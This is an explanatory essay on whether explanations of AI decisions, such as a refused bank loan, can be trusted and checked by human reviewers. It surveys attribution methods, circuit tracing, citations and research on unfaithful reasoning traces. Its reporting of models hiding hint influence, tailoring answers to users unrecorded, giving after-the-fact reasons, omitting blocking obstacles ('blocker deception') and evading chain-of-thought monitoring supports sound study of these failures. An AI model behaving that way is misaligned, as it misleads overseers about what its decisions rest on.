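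Whatever a model knows without the file comes from its training examples, so these are also inputs to every decision. Attribution to training examples means estimating how the output would differ if the developer had trained the model without some of them. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to do this for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They found groups of training images that helped the model more together than separately, and others that were partly redundant, which creates the same problem as repeated passages. A large language model, however, learns from vastly more material, and retraining it without some of the examples would be very expensive. The results would also be more useful to the developer, who can change the training data, than to the bank's reviewer.

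### Tracing the steps inside the model

Deleting text can show that a passage mattered, but not how the model used it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for diagramming the steps between a model's input and its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this diagram an attribution graph.

The numbers inside a language model rarely have a clear meaning, because each helps represent many unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculations using components called features. Only about a hundred features are active for each token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "inside an acronym". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained up to 30 million features.

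When the researchers substituted the imitation for the original parts of a smaller model, the most likely next token changed in about half of the test cases, which excluded the most predictable ones. To study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the output match the original model's exactly. They also keep the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words to draw on, fixed. Each feature's activity is then a sum of contributions from words, correction terms and earlier features, and the software draws an arrow for each contribution.

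In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and wrote "DAG". The graph shows a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and from those to a feature for writing "DAG". A reader learns considerably more from these paths than from a score for each word.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. If each arrow were described in a 20-word sentence, reading about just 10,000 of them would take 14 hours. The researchers instead group similar features by hand and follow the main paths in an interactive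 display.

The method's biggest gap is attention, which it freezes. A graph therefore shows what information moved from one place in the text to another, but not why the model selected it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph attributes this to a feature for text that follows "(b)", and doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. This is a serious limitation for long files, where much of the task is selecting the right passage. For the loan, a graph might show that the missed payment contributed to the refusal, but not why the model relied on that entry and passed over a later letter disputing it.

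Other parts of the calculation are contained in the correction terms, which have no interpretation. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were correction terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" feature. When the researchers changed features to test their graphs, the effects generally matched the main paths, but predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

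Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which the missing attention made their graphs essentially useless, so their published examples are a favourable selection. Even the useful graphs took a few hours of human effort to understand for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic, and they captured just a fraction of the model's computation. If a 50-word prompt took three hours and the work grew only in proportion to length, a 6,000-word loan file would take 360 hours.

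Software has since automated some of the preparation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models, and a website for exploring them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. The library and website save researchers from building their own software, but people still have to interpret the graphs. Anthropic suggested that AI might eventually help with interpretation too.

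### Citations written by the model

The bank's reviewer has neither 360 hours nor access to the model's internals, so she may ask the model to cite its sources. This takes almost no effort, and she can check a citation by opening the passage. But the model also generates the citations, so it can cite a passage that supports the refusal even if a different passage caused it.

Someone also has to decide how much text each citation should cover. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on documents divided into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences, comparing only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citations were usually best with chunks of four to eight sentences, even though single sentences seem better for the reader and several benchmarks require them. Citation scores at the best chunk size were between 2% and 97% higher than with single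 sentences, with a median of 40%, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed.

They think that a single sentence is often not enough evidence. In their example, the model cites the sentence that names a medieval nobleman, Alberic III, but omits the neighbouring sentences that explain the family relationship. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, however. A cited chunk counts as relevant if it contains any relevant information, which is more likely with eight sentences than with one. Larger chunks also take longer to check. For an answer with ten claims and one citation each, the reviewer would read about 200 words if the citations were single sentences and about 1,600 words, which takes just under seven minutes, if they were eight-sentence chunks.

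A reviewer can get more from citations by combining them with deletion experiments. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the passages that caused it don't support it. They found that showing a language model the passages ContextCite had identified made it much better at checking its own statements.

The refusal would pass that check, because the entry in the credit report caused the statement about the missed payment and does record a missed payment in March. To discover the mistake, the reviewer has to notice that the account belongs to someone else. The account holder's details may be several lines above the entry, outside a one-sentence citation.

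## Do written reasoning steps report what a decision rested on?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the loan case, this reasoning trace might show whether the model ever compared the account holder's details with the applicant's. A trace seems the natural way to explain a decision based on a long file, because it is in ordinary language and covers only the entries the model is working with.

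The trace may also be part of how the model decides. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to solve a problem with many steps in one go. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) rely on this argument in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The model needs the written steps if the task is hard enough, but on an easy task they may only justify an answer it would have given anyway.

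A reasoning trace can be legible, meaning easy to follow, without being faithful to what the model does. Emmons and colleagues define coverage as whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. A trace can have full coverage and still omit part of what the decision rested on.

Suppose the loan file contains an email in which the branch manager calls the applicant a nuisance, and this tips the model towards refusal. In the trace, the model discusses her income, the loan size and the missed payment, and concludes that the risk is too high. Anyone can follow the trace and reach the same decision from it, so it is legible and has full coverage in Emmons and colleagues' sense, but it isn't faithful because it omits the email that influenced the decision.

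### Planted hints

Nobody can yet read a model's reasons from its computation and compare them with its written reasoning. Researchers instead add something to the prompt that could change the answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The best-known test is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025. A model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as an expert's opinion. If it switches to the option in the hint, the hint presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

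*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

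The result depended a lot on which of two methods Young used to judge the traces. In the first, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second accepted any trace with certain keywords, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and passed the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
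|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion shows why the methods disagree. In a trace, a model might write that a professor favours option B and that it will work the problem out independently, then give arguments for B. The trace contains the keyword, but it presents the opinion as something the model set aside. A reviewer needs the stricter test because she can't learn from a passing mention that the opinion determined the answer.

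DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that the judge was more lenient about what counted as an acknowledgment. The two figures therefore can't show whether traces have become more faithful over time.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test that is closer to the case of a loan file. It examines whether the written reasoning of 15 newer open-weight models shows that they are tailoring an answer to the user's preferences. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political views appear either in the user's message or in the result of a lookup, and either as a short summary or as raw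 material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

Among the answers that matched the user's views, the researchers measured the share of reasoning traces that contained a stated decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this share was lower when the views came from a lookup than when they came from the message, and lower for raw material than for a summary. The difference between message and lookup ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

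Gema and colleagues calculate the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision in their traces. They multiply the share of answers that follow the preference by the share of those answers whose traces don't record the decision. If 50% of answers follow the preference and 40% of those have traces that don't record the decision, the result is 20% of all answers.

Some of these cases may be coincidences. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference in each condition. The researchers tested both opposing preferences in every scenario, so a model that took a side but ignored the preferences would match about half the time. They tried to limit coincidental matches by counting only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue. But if raw emails influence the answer less than a summary does, fewer traces will record a decision to tailor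 the answer, even if every trace is faithful.

The result should still concern the bank, because a loan file consists largely of raw documents, many of which an agent fetches by lookup. Instructions may not help much. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the difference between messages and lookups for seven of the 15 models. For the Qwen 3.5 models, the difference narrowed mostly because they left more tailoring unrecorded when the views came from the message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 percentage points.

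### Valid answers and invalid traces

A trace that omits a cause may still contain steps that influenced the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting text into the traces of three models. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without an insertion, the expected item (Einstein in this example) appeared in more than 99% of answers. The researchers then inserted a sentence giving a reason to leave that item out, written as if it were the model's own. Some reasons were mild, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were absurd, for example hatred of all humans. With these insertions, the expected item appeared in 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the type of reason.

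When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave another explanation, such as a wish to include a range of fields. They acknowledged the absurd reasons in 1% to 18% of cases and the mild ones in 14% to 71%. The inserted sentences were artificial, but the experiment suggests that a reviewer should read the trace written at the time of the decision, because if she asks the model afterwards why it declined the loan, she may get a new explanation that had no part in the refusal.

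The steps in a trace can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this with artificial school mathematics problems, because software can check every step of the solution. The software tests whether each step uses quantities the trace has already defined, whether those are the quantities the problem calls for, and whether the arithmetic is correct.

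In one problem, there are 21 manatees in each salt marsh and 21 salivary glands in each manatee. A reasoning trace that uses the number of manatees where it should use the number of glands still has correct arithmetic and the right total, so the mistake shows up only if someone checks where each number came from. A loan assessment would make the same kind of mistake if it took the applicant's income from her partner's payslip, which happened to show the same amount.

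In one experiment, small models were trained on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid reasoning traces. On problems of that length, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On problems of 23 operations, 58% of answers were correct, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities.

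The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems never produced a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations. Most of their correct answers were on short problems, which they could apparently solve without a relevant trace. On problems with 15 operations, they got only about 20% right, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. But a model trained on lightly scrambled traces got 60% of the hardest problems right, slightly more than the model trained on intact traces, although none of its traces was valid.

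These models had 124 million parameters and were trained only on such puzzles, so the percentages don't carry over to a model that a bank would use. Puduppully and colleagues also note that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they didn't measure faithfulness. Still, the traces got worse faster than the answers as the problems moved away from the training examples, so accurate decisions on past loans aren't enough to show that a model's traces are sound.

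### Can a reader follow the steps?

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure legibility and coverage because nobody can measure faithfulness directly. Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each trace from 0 to 4 on both. For legibility, 0 means the trace is gibberish or in the wrong language, and 4 means the user can easily follow everything. For coverage, 0 means the trace contains none of the necessary steps, and 4 means it contains all of them, as a complete mathematical proof does. A trace in the wrong language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

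They tested the grader on traces they had deliberately damaged. Replacing words with nonsense or encoding the text lowered the legibility score, and removing important steps lowered the coverage score. They then graded five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average legibility was between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum score, and average coverage was between 95.3% and 99.4%.

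They included only difficult questions that the model had answered correctly. On easy questions, the trace may not be the reasoning that produced the answer, and on questions the model got wrong, a muddled trace may just mean that the question was too hard for it. This selection makes sense for tracking whether models still reason in readable language. But the scores are less useful to a reviewer who is looking for wrong decisions, because they leave out the questions the model got wrong.

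A loan decision may also be too easy for the argument about necessary steps to apply. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. It attributed this partly to the model's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps, although complex tasks still seemed to require them. According to the news site Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve, without writing anything down, mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour. Such a model could probably weigh a low income, a large loan and a missed payment without writing down its reasoning.

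Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, test legibility by whether a much weaker model can use a strong model's reasoning trace. They cut the trace off at various points, keeping anywhere from the first 2% to the whole text, and let the weaker model continue from there. The score is the weaker model's average accuracy across the cut-off points. If the strong model skips a step that only it can fill in, the weaker one gets stuck.

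They collected more than 84,000 traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and law school admission questions. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12. Yet Emmons and colleagues' grader gave it 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The tasks differed, but a capable grader may also overlook a missing step because it can fill in the step itself. A loan officer who knows less about finance than the model whose trace she is reading could be in the weaker model's position.

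Concise traces often scored poorly. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens, about two minutes of reading, and came seventh. OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716 tokens, or 18 minutes of reading, and came second. The ranking stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for length, and when they used only the part of each trace before the answer first appeared. But a small language model doesn't get tired or lose its place, so the test can't show whether the longer traces would help a person.

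### Long traces and their summaries

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the mistakes in a model's reasoning trace. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four couldn't connect conclusions to the statements they depended on, because the model kept correcting itself and changing direction. Some checked individual claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

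The nine participants, aged 21 to 31, asked for a shorter format that highlighted the assumptions and turning points, but they didn't all look at the same parts. One began with the model's plan, another went to the key assumptions and results, and another looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. The sample is small, but their habits suggest that no single summary would suit every reviewer.

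Chen and colleagues built a tool that keeps the full reasoning trace and adds a map of it. The software splits the trace into sentences, links each claim to the earlier ones it depends on, and flags possible errors. To find errors, it searches the web for evidence and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow. The user can open the original text at a flagged step. In interviews, 16 participants generally found this more helpful than plain text, though they still had to judge whether each flag was right.

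Most users of commercial models never see the full trace. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the developers provide only summaries of the traces. Developers have reasons besides readability to withhold the full traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out.

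A summary removes repetition and dead ends and can put the main reasons first, but it can also remove a doubt that matters to the decision. Suppose the loan model writes, "The address on this account differs from the application. She may have moved. The account shows a missed payment in March." A summary might read, "The model reviewed the credit report and found a missed payment in March." This is accurate and easier to read, but it leaves out the address mismatch, which would have given the reviewer a reason to check whose account it was.

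*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) describes explanations as lossy compression, which shortens the original by permanently discarding information. In Young's test, the model with the longest traces wrote a median of 3,818 tokens per multiple-choice question, or about 2,860 words. A 100-word summary would be about 1/29 as long. The trace may already omit causes of the decision, and the summary omits parts of the trace, so even a summary that matches the trace perfectly can be no more faithful to the decision than the trace is.

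The final answer often omits even more than the reasoning trace. Searching only for keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a brief reply has little room for reasons, so Young's description of this as systematic suppression seems too strong. Whatever the reason for the omission, a reviewer who sees only the answer won't learn about the hint.

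The same problem affects reports on finished work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. If the bank's agent couldn't open the March bank statement and recommended a refusal anyway, that would be one of the first things the reviewer needed to know.

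A bank that sees only summaries can't run most of these tests itself, and depends on what the developer publishes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers regularly report on five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the full traces and the relevant details of the model's design
- how legible the traces are, on a scale from 0 to 4
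- how faithful they are
- how much harmful behaviour the developer's monitoring misses
- how much better monitoring works with the traces than without them

Several tests are useful for checking whether a reasoning trace is faithful, because each detects a different failure. Planted hints can reveal a justification that the model made up to fit its answer. Altering the trace shows whether the answer depends on it at all. Rewording the trace while keeping its meaning shows whether the exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. If it does, the model's performance drops.

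Davies and Bearman compared these proposals with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026. All three companies fully reported how much the traces improve monitoring, but only partly reported the other four items, and differences in their methods made the results hard to compare. Davies and Bearman concede that disclosure may not be enough to keep traces readable, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while reporting that its traces had become substantially harder to monitor. Such figures could help the bank choose a model, but they are averages, so the reviewer can't use them to determine whether the trace for this application left something out.

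### How people explain their own choices

A loan officer's account of her own decision can have the same faults. It can leave out something that influenced her, much as a trace can leave out a planted hint. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

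Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published another such experiment in 2005. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the swapped-in face had.

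Even an accurate explanation from a person is selective. Sarkar summarizes research by Tim Miller, who found that people explain why one thing happened instead of another, pick a few causes out of a possibly infinite number, and adapt the explanation to what they think the listener believes. An employee who arrives late can just say that the bus didn't come and she had to walk, because her manager already knows how she normally gets to work. Which causes to pick also depends on the question. "She missed a payment" explains why a bank declined one applicant and approved another with the same income, but not why the bank counts missed payments so heavily.

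Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to an unfairly high standard. They point out that judges and officials have to give reasons, but nobody asks them to describe what happened in their brains, and conclude that reasons of the same kind should be enough from an algorithm. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency in some situations.

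In lending, there are good reasons to hold a model's explanations to a higher standard than a colleague's. A reviewer has a lifetime of experience with people's motives and can often tell when a colleague's reasons don't add up, but she has much less experience with language models. A colleague can also lose her job over a dishonest explanation. A fault in the model can affect every applicant, while a loan officer's bad habit affects only the applications she handles.

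A model's computation is open to inspection, unlike a brain's. Sarkar doubts that this is much of an advantage, because somebody still has to summarize the numbers inside the model before anyone can understand them. A more practical difference is that the bank can remove the missed payment from the file and rerun the model with everything else unchanged. It can't do that with a loan officer, who will remember the first file.

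## How much can a reviewer take in?

Even if the bank had a faithful explanation of every decision, its reviewer would still have to read each one, compare it with the file, then start on the next application. One limit on how much she can manage is working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it.

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a later estimate of about four items when people can't rehearse them.

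Neither number is a good guide to how long an explanation should be, because a single item can contain a lot of information if the reader already knows it. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who recognizes CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, an experienced loan officer may take in "lost her job and fell behind" as one familiar story, where a trainee sees four separate entries.

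The limit applies only to what a reader has to keep in mind at once. She can check ten unrelated entries one at a time and forget each before moving to the next. But to work out how three interacting inputs produced a score, she has to think about all three together, which can be harder than checking the ten unrelated entries.

People don't always want the shortest explanation. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, compared explanations with three and six inputs for advertisements and loan decisions, and found that people would tolerate some complexity. This finding is only about preference, and doesn't show how well people understood the longer explanations.

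### What makes an explanation slow to use

Two related studies measured understanding more directly. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed people a few facts about an alien, a set of rules about what it likes to eat, and a recommended meal, then asked whether the meal followed from the facts and rules. In another version, the rules concerned medicines. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

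The researchers varied the number of rules (one per line), the number of terms in each rule's conclusion, how often the same input appeared, and how many new concepts the explanation introduced. A new concept is a definition the reader needs for a later rule, such as "coughing or checking the news counts as windy".

Lage, Chen and colleagues repeated this with two more tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). In one, participants worked out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one fact would change whether the recommendation was right. The table shows how many extra seconds people who answered correctly took for each addition, with the range covering the food and medicine versions.

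| Addition | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One term in each conclusion | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| One more appearance of an input | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance, but new concepts clearly slowed people down. In both studies, people were also 8 to 15 seconds faster when a concept was defined inside the rules that used it than when it had its own line and name. The researchers had expected the opposite. Categories help a reader who already thinks in those terms, but she has to learn any that are new to her. A bank that groups 301 inputs under invented headings to shorten its explanations may therefore make them slower to read.

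Satisfaction mostly fell as response time rose, but accuracy suffered much less. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues found a few significant effects, but not all in the same direction. In the medicine version, longer explanations slightly lowered accuracy, while additional concepts raised it.

These results don't show that long explanations are safe as long as readers are patient. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so difficulty showed up as extra time. A reviewer with a queue of applications can't always take the extra seconds, and may make mistakes instead. The researchers also excluded anyone who did badly on the practice questions, which left 452 of 600 people in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second.

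The questions about a changed fact are the closest to the reviewer's job, since she needs to know whether correcting an entry would change the decision. People generally took longer to answer these questions than to work out a recommendation, and got more of them wrong.

Even so, the participants only had to check whether a recommendation agreed with its explanation. The declined loan would pass that check, because the other customer's missed payment appears in both the file and the explanation.

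### Visible models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people notice when a model makes a mistake. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of its inputs. Some participants saw a version with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the predictions were nearly always the same across groups, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

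In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without weights. Following it more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

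The last two apartments were strange. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overvalued it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. In principle they could have spotted the problem, since that weight was on the screen next to the number of bathrooms. On the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made better estimates than people who had one.

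A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model when they didn't get this message, but the difference essentially disappeared when they did.

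The researchers attribute the missed mistakes to information overload. That fits one of their later analyses, in which people who saw all eight weights did worst on several measures. But the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, and two weights are easy to hold in working memory. It seems more likely that the weights drew people's attention to the arithmetic and away from the apartment. If so, even a short explanation could make the bank's reviewer less likely to notice something odd in the file.

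There are limits to how far these results apply, because the participants were laypeople and all four experiments used the same kind of model on the same task. The warning message also named the exact problem. The bank's software could do that only if it could detect that something was unusual, and one missed payment on a credit report isn't unusual. Many more experiments have tested the larger question of whether explanations help reviewers make better decisions overall.

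### Minutes per application

Each participant in these experiments handled about a dozen cases, but a reviewer may have hundreds. Suppose she works seven hours a day. A 20-word sentence about one input takes her five seconds to read, and comparing it with the applicant's documents takes another minute.

| Applications per day | Minutes for each | Inputs she can read about | Inputs she can read about and check |
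|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 252 | 19 |
| 60 | 7 | 84 | 6 |
| 140 | 3 | 36 | 2 |
| 420 | 1 | 12 | 0 |

These figures leave no time for making the decision or writing it up. With 140 applications a day, she can read a full page about each, but can check only two of its 25 entries. If a file contains one wrong entry that is equally likely to be any of the 301 inputs, two checks will find it less than 1% of the time. Checking the largest attributions first should improve her chances. In the declined application, she would start with the missed payment, though she would still have to notice whose payment it was.

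Shortening the explanation therefore saves little time, because the reviewer spends most of her time checking. Halving the length of the sentences would save her only 2.5 of the 65 seconds she spends on each input.

Some professions already have far more to review than they can handle. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security company, in which teams that watch for computer attacks received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. The teams considered 83% of the alerts false. Nurses in intensive care can face up to 350 alarms per bed per day. Conklin and colleagues point out that it is rational to stop believing the display after enough false alarms, although this is disastrous when a real alarm arrives.

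### Approvals in 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of reviewers approving a system's decisions very quickly comes from health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at the US insurer Cigna. It compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis, and flags the claim if the pair isn't on a list of accepted combinations. A company doctor then signs the denial.

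According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. At a normal reading speed, that is enough time to read fewer than five words. Reviewing all the claims at that pace would have taken about 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims at a time.

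One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a physician, appealed twice, and seven months after it was done, an outside doctor read his records and found the test medically necessary. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so a mistake by the system would seldom be noticed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It says the system only matches codes, without using algorithms, AI or machine learning, and that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that claims declined through PXDX are less than 1% of the total. Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that the company also says each of these claims gets an individual review and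 doctors receive no more than 50 at a time.

The company's statements don't explain how an individual review could fit into 1.2 seconds. That figure is an average, so if a few claims received real attention, the rest received even less. It suggests that the doctors contributed very little to the result, though it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, since a simple list of codes may be right most of the time. At that speed, the doctors would have contributed just as little if a sophisticated AI had replaced the list and attached an excellent explanation to every claim.

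Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. At the end of March 2025, the judge let their claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the patients amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025).

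By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and both sides were still gathering evidence. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked for a schedule in which arguments over whether the case can cover a wider class of patients would continue until March 2027. A ruling on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate therefore seems some way off, and it will depend on what the law counts as a review. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

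### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents ask for approval in smaller steps. A coding agent, for example, may wait for the user to allow each command. People who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them closely, which developers call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified this fatigue as a core vulnerability.

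Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they can evidently say no, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

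Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product, which now has software approve most actions by default. The software blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them, and people may be more careful with their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but testers who had answered more than 50 requests may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how quickly they clicked.

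Other studies from 2026 found fewer bad approvals, but still many. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of requests in which an agent went beyond its task. The rate was highest among people who had written their own rules beforehand. They saw only the actions that those rules referred to them, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules made anyone careless.

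*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that people approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but only 24% with one that explained the consequences. Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, so some bad approvals happen because people can't tell from the prompt what they are agreeing to, rather than because of fatigue.

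Half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, which gave people a good reason to stay alert. Real work is probably more like what Anthropic's testers faced, with one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. If one loan file in a thousand contains another customer's missed payment, the bank's reviewer will also spend nearly all her time confirming that nothing is wrong.

Many users respond by giving up the review altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Users who kept the prompts on could face hundreds per session, and some prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

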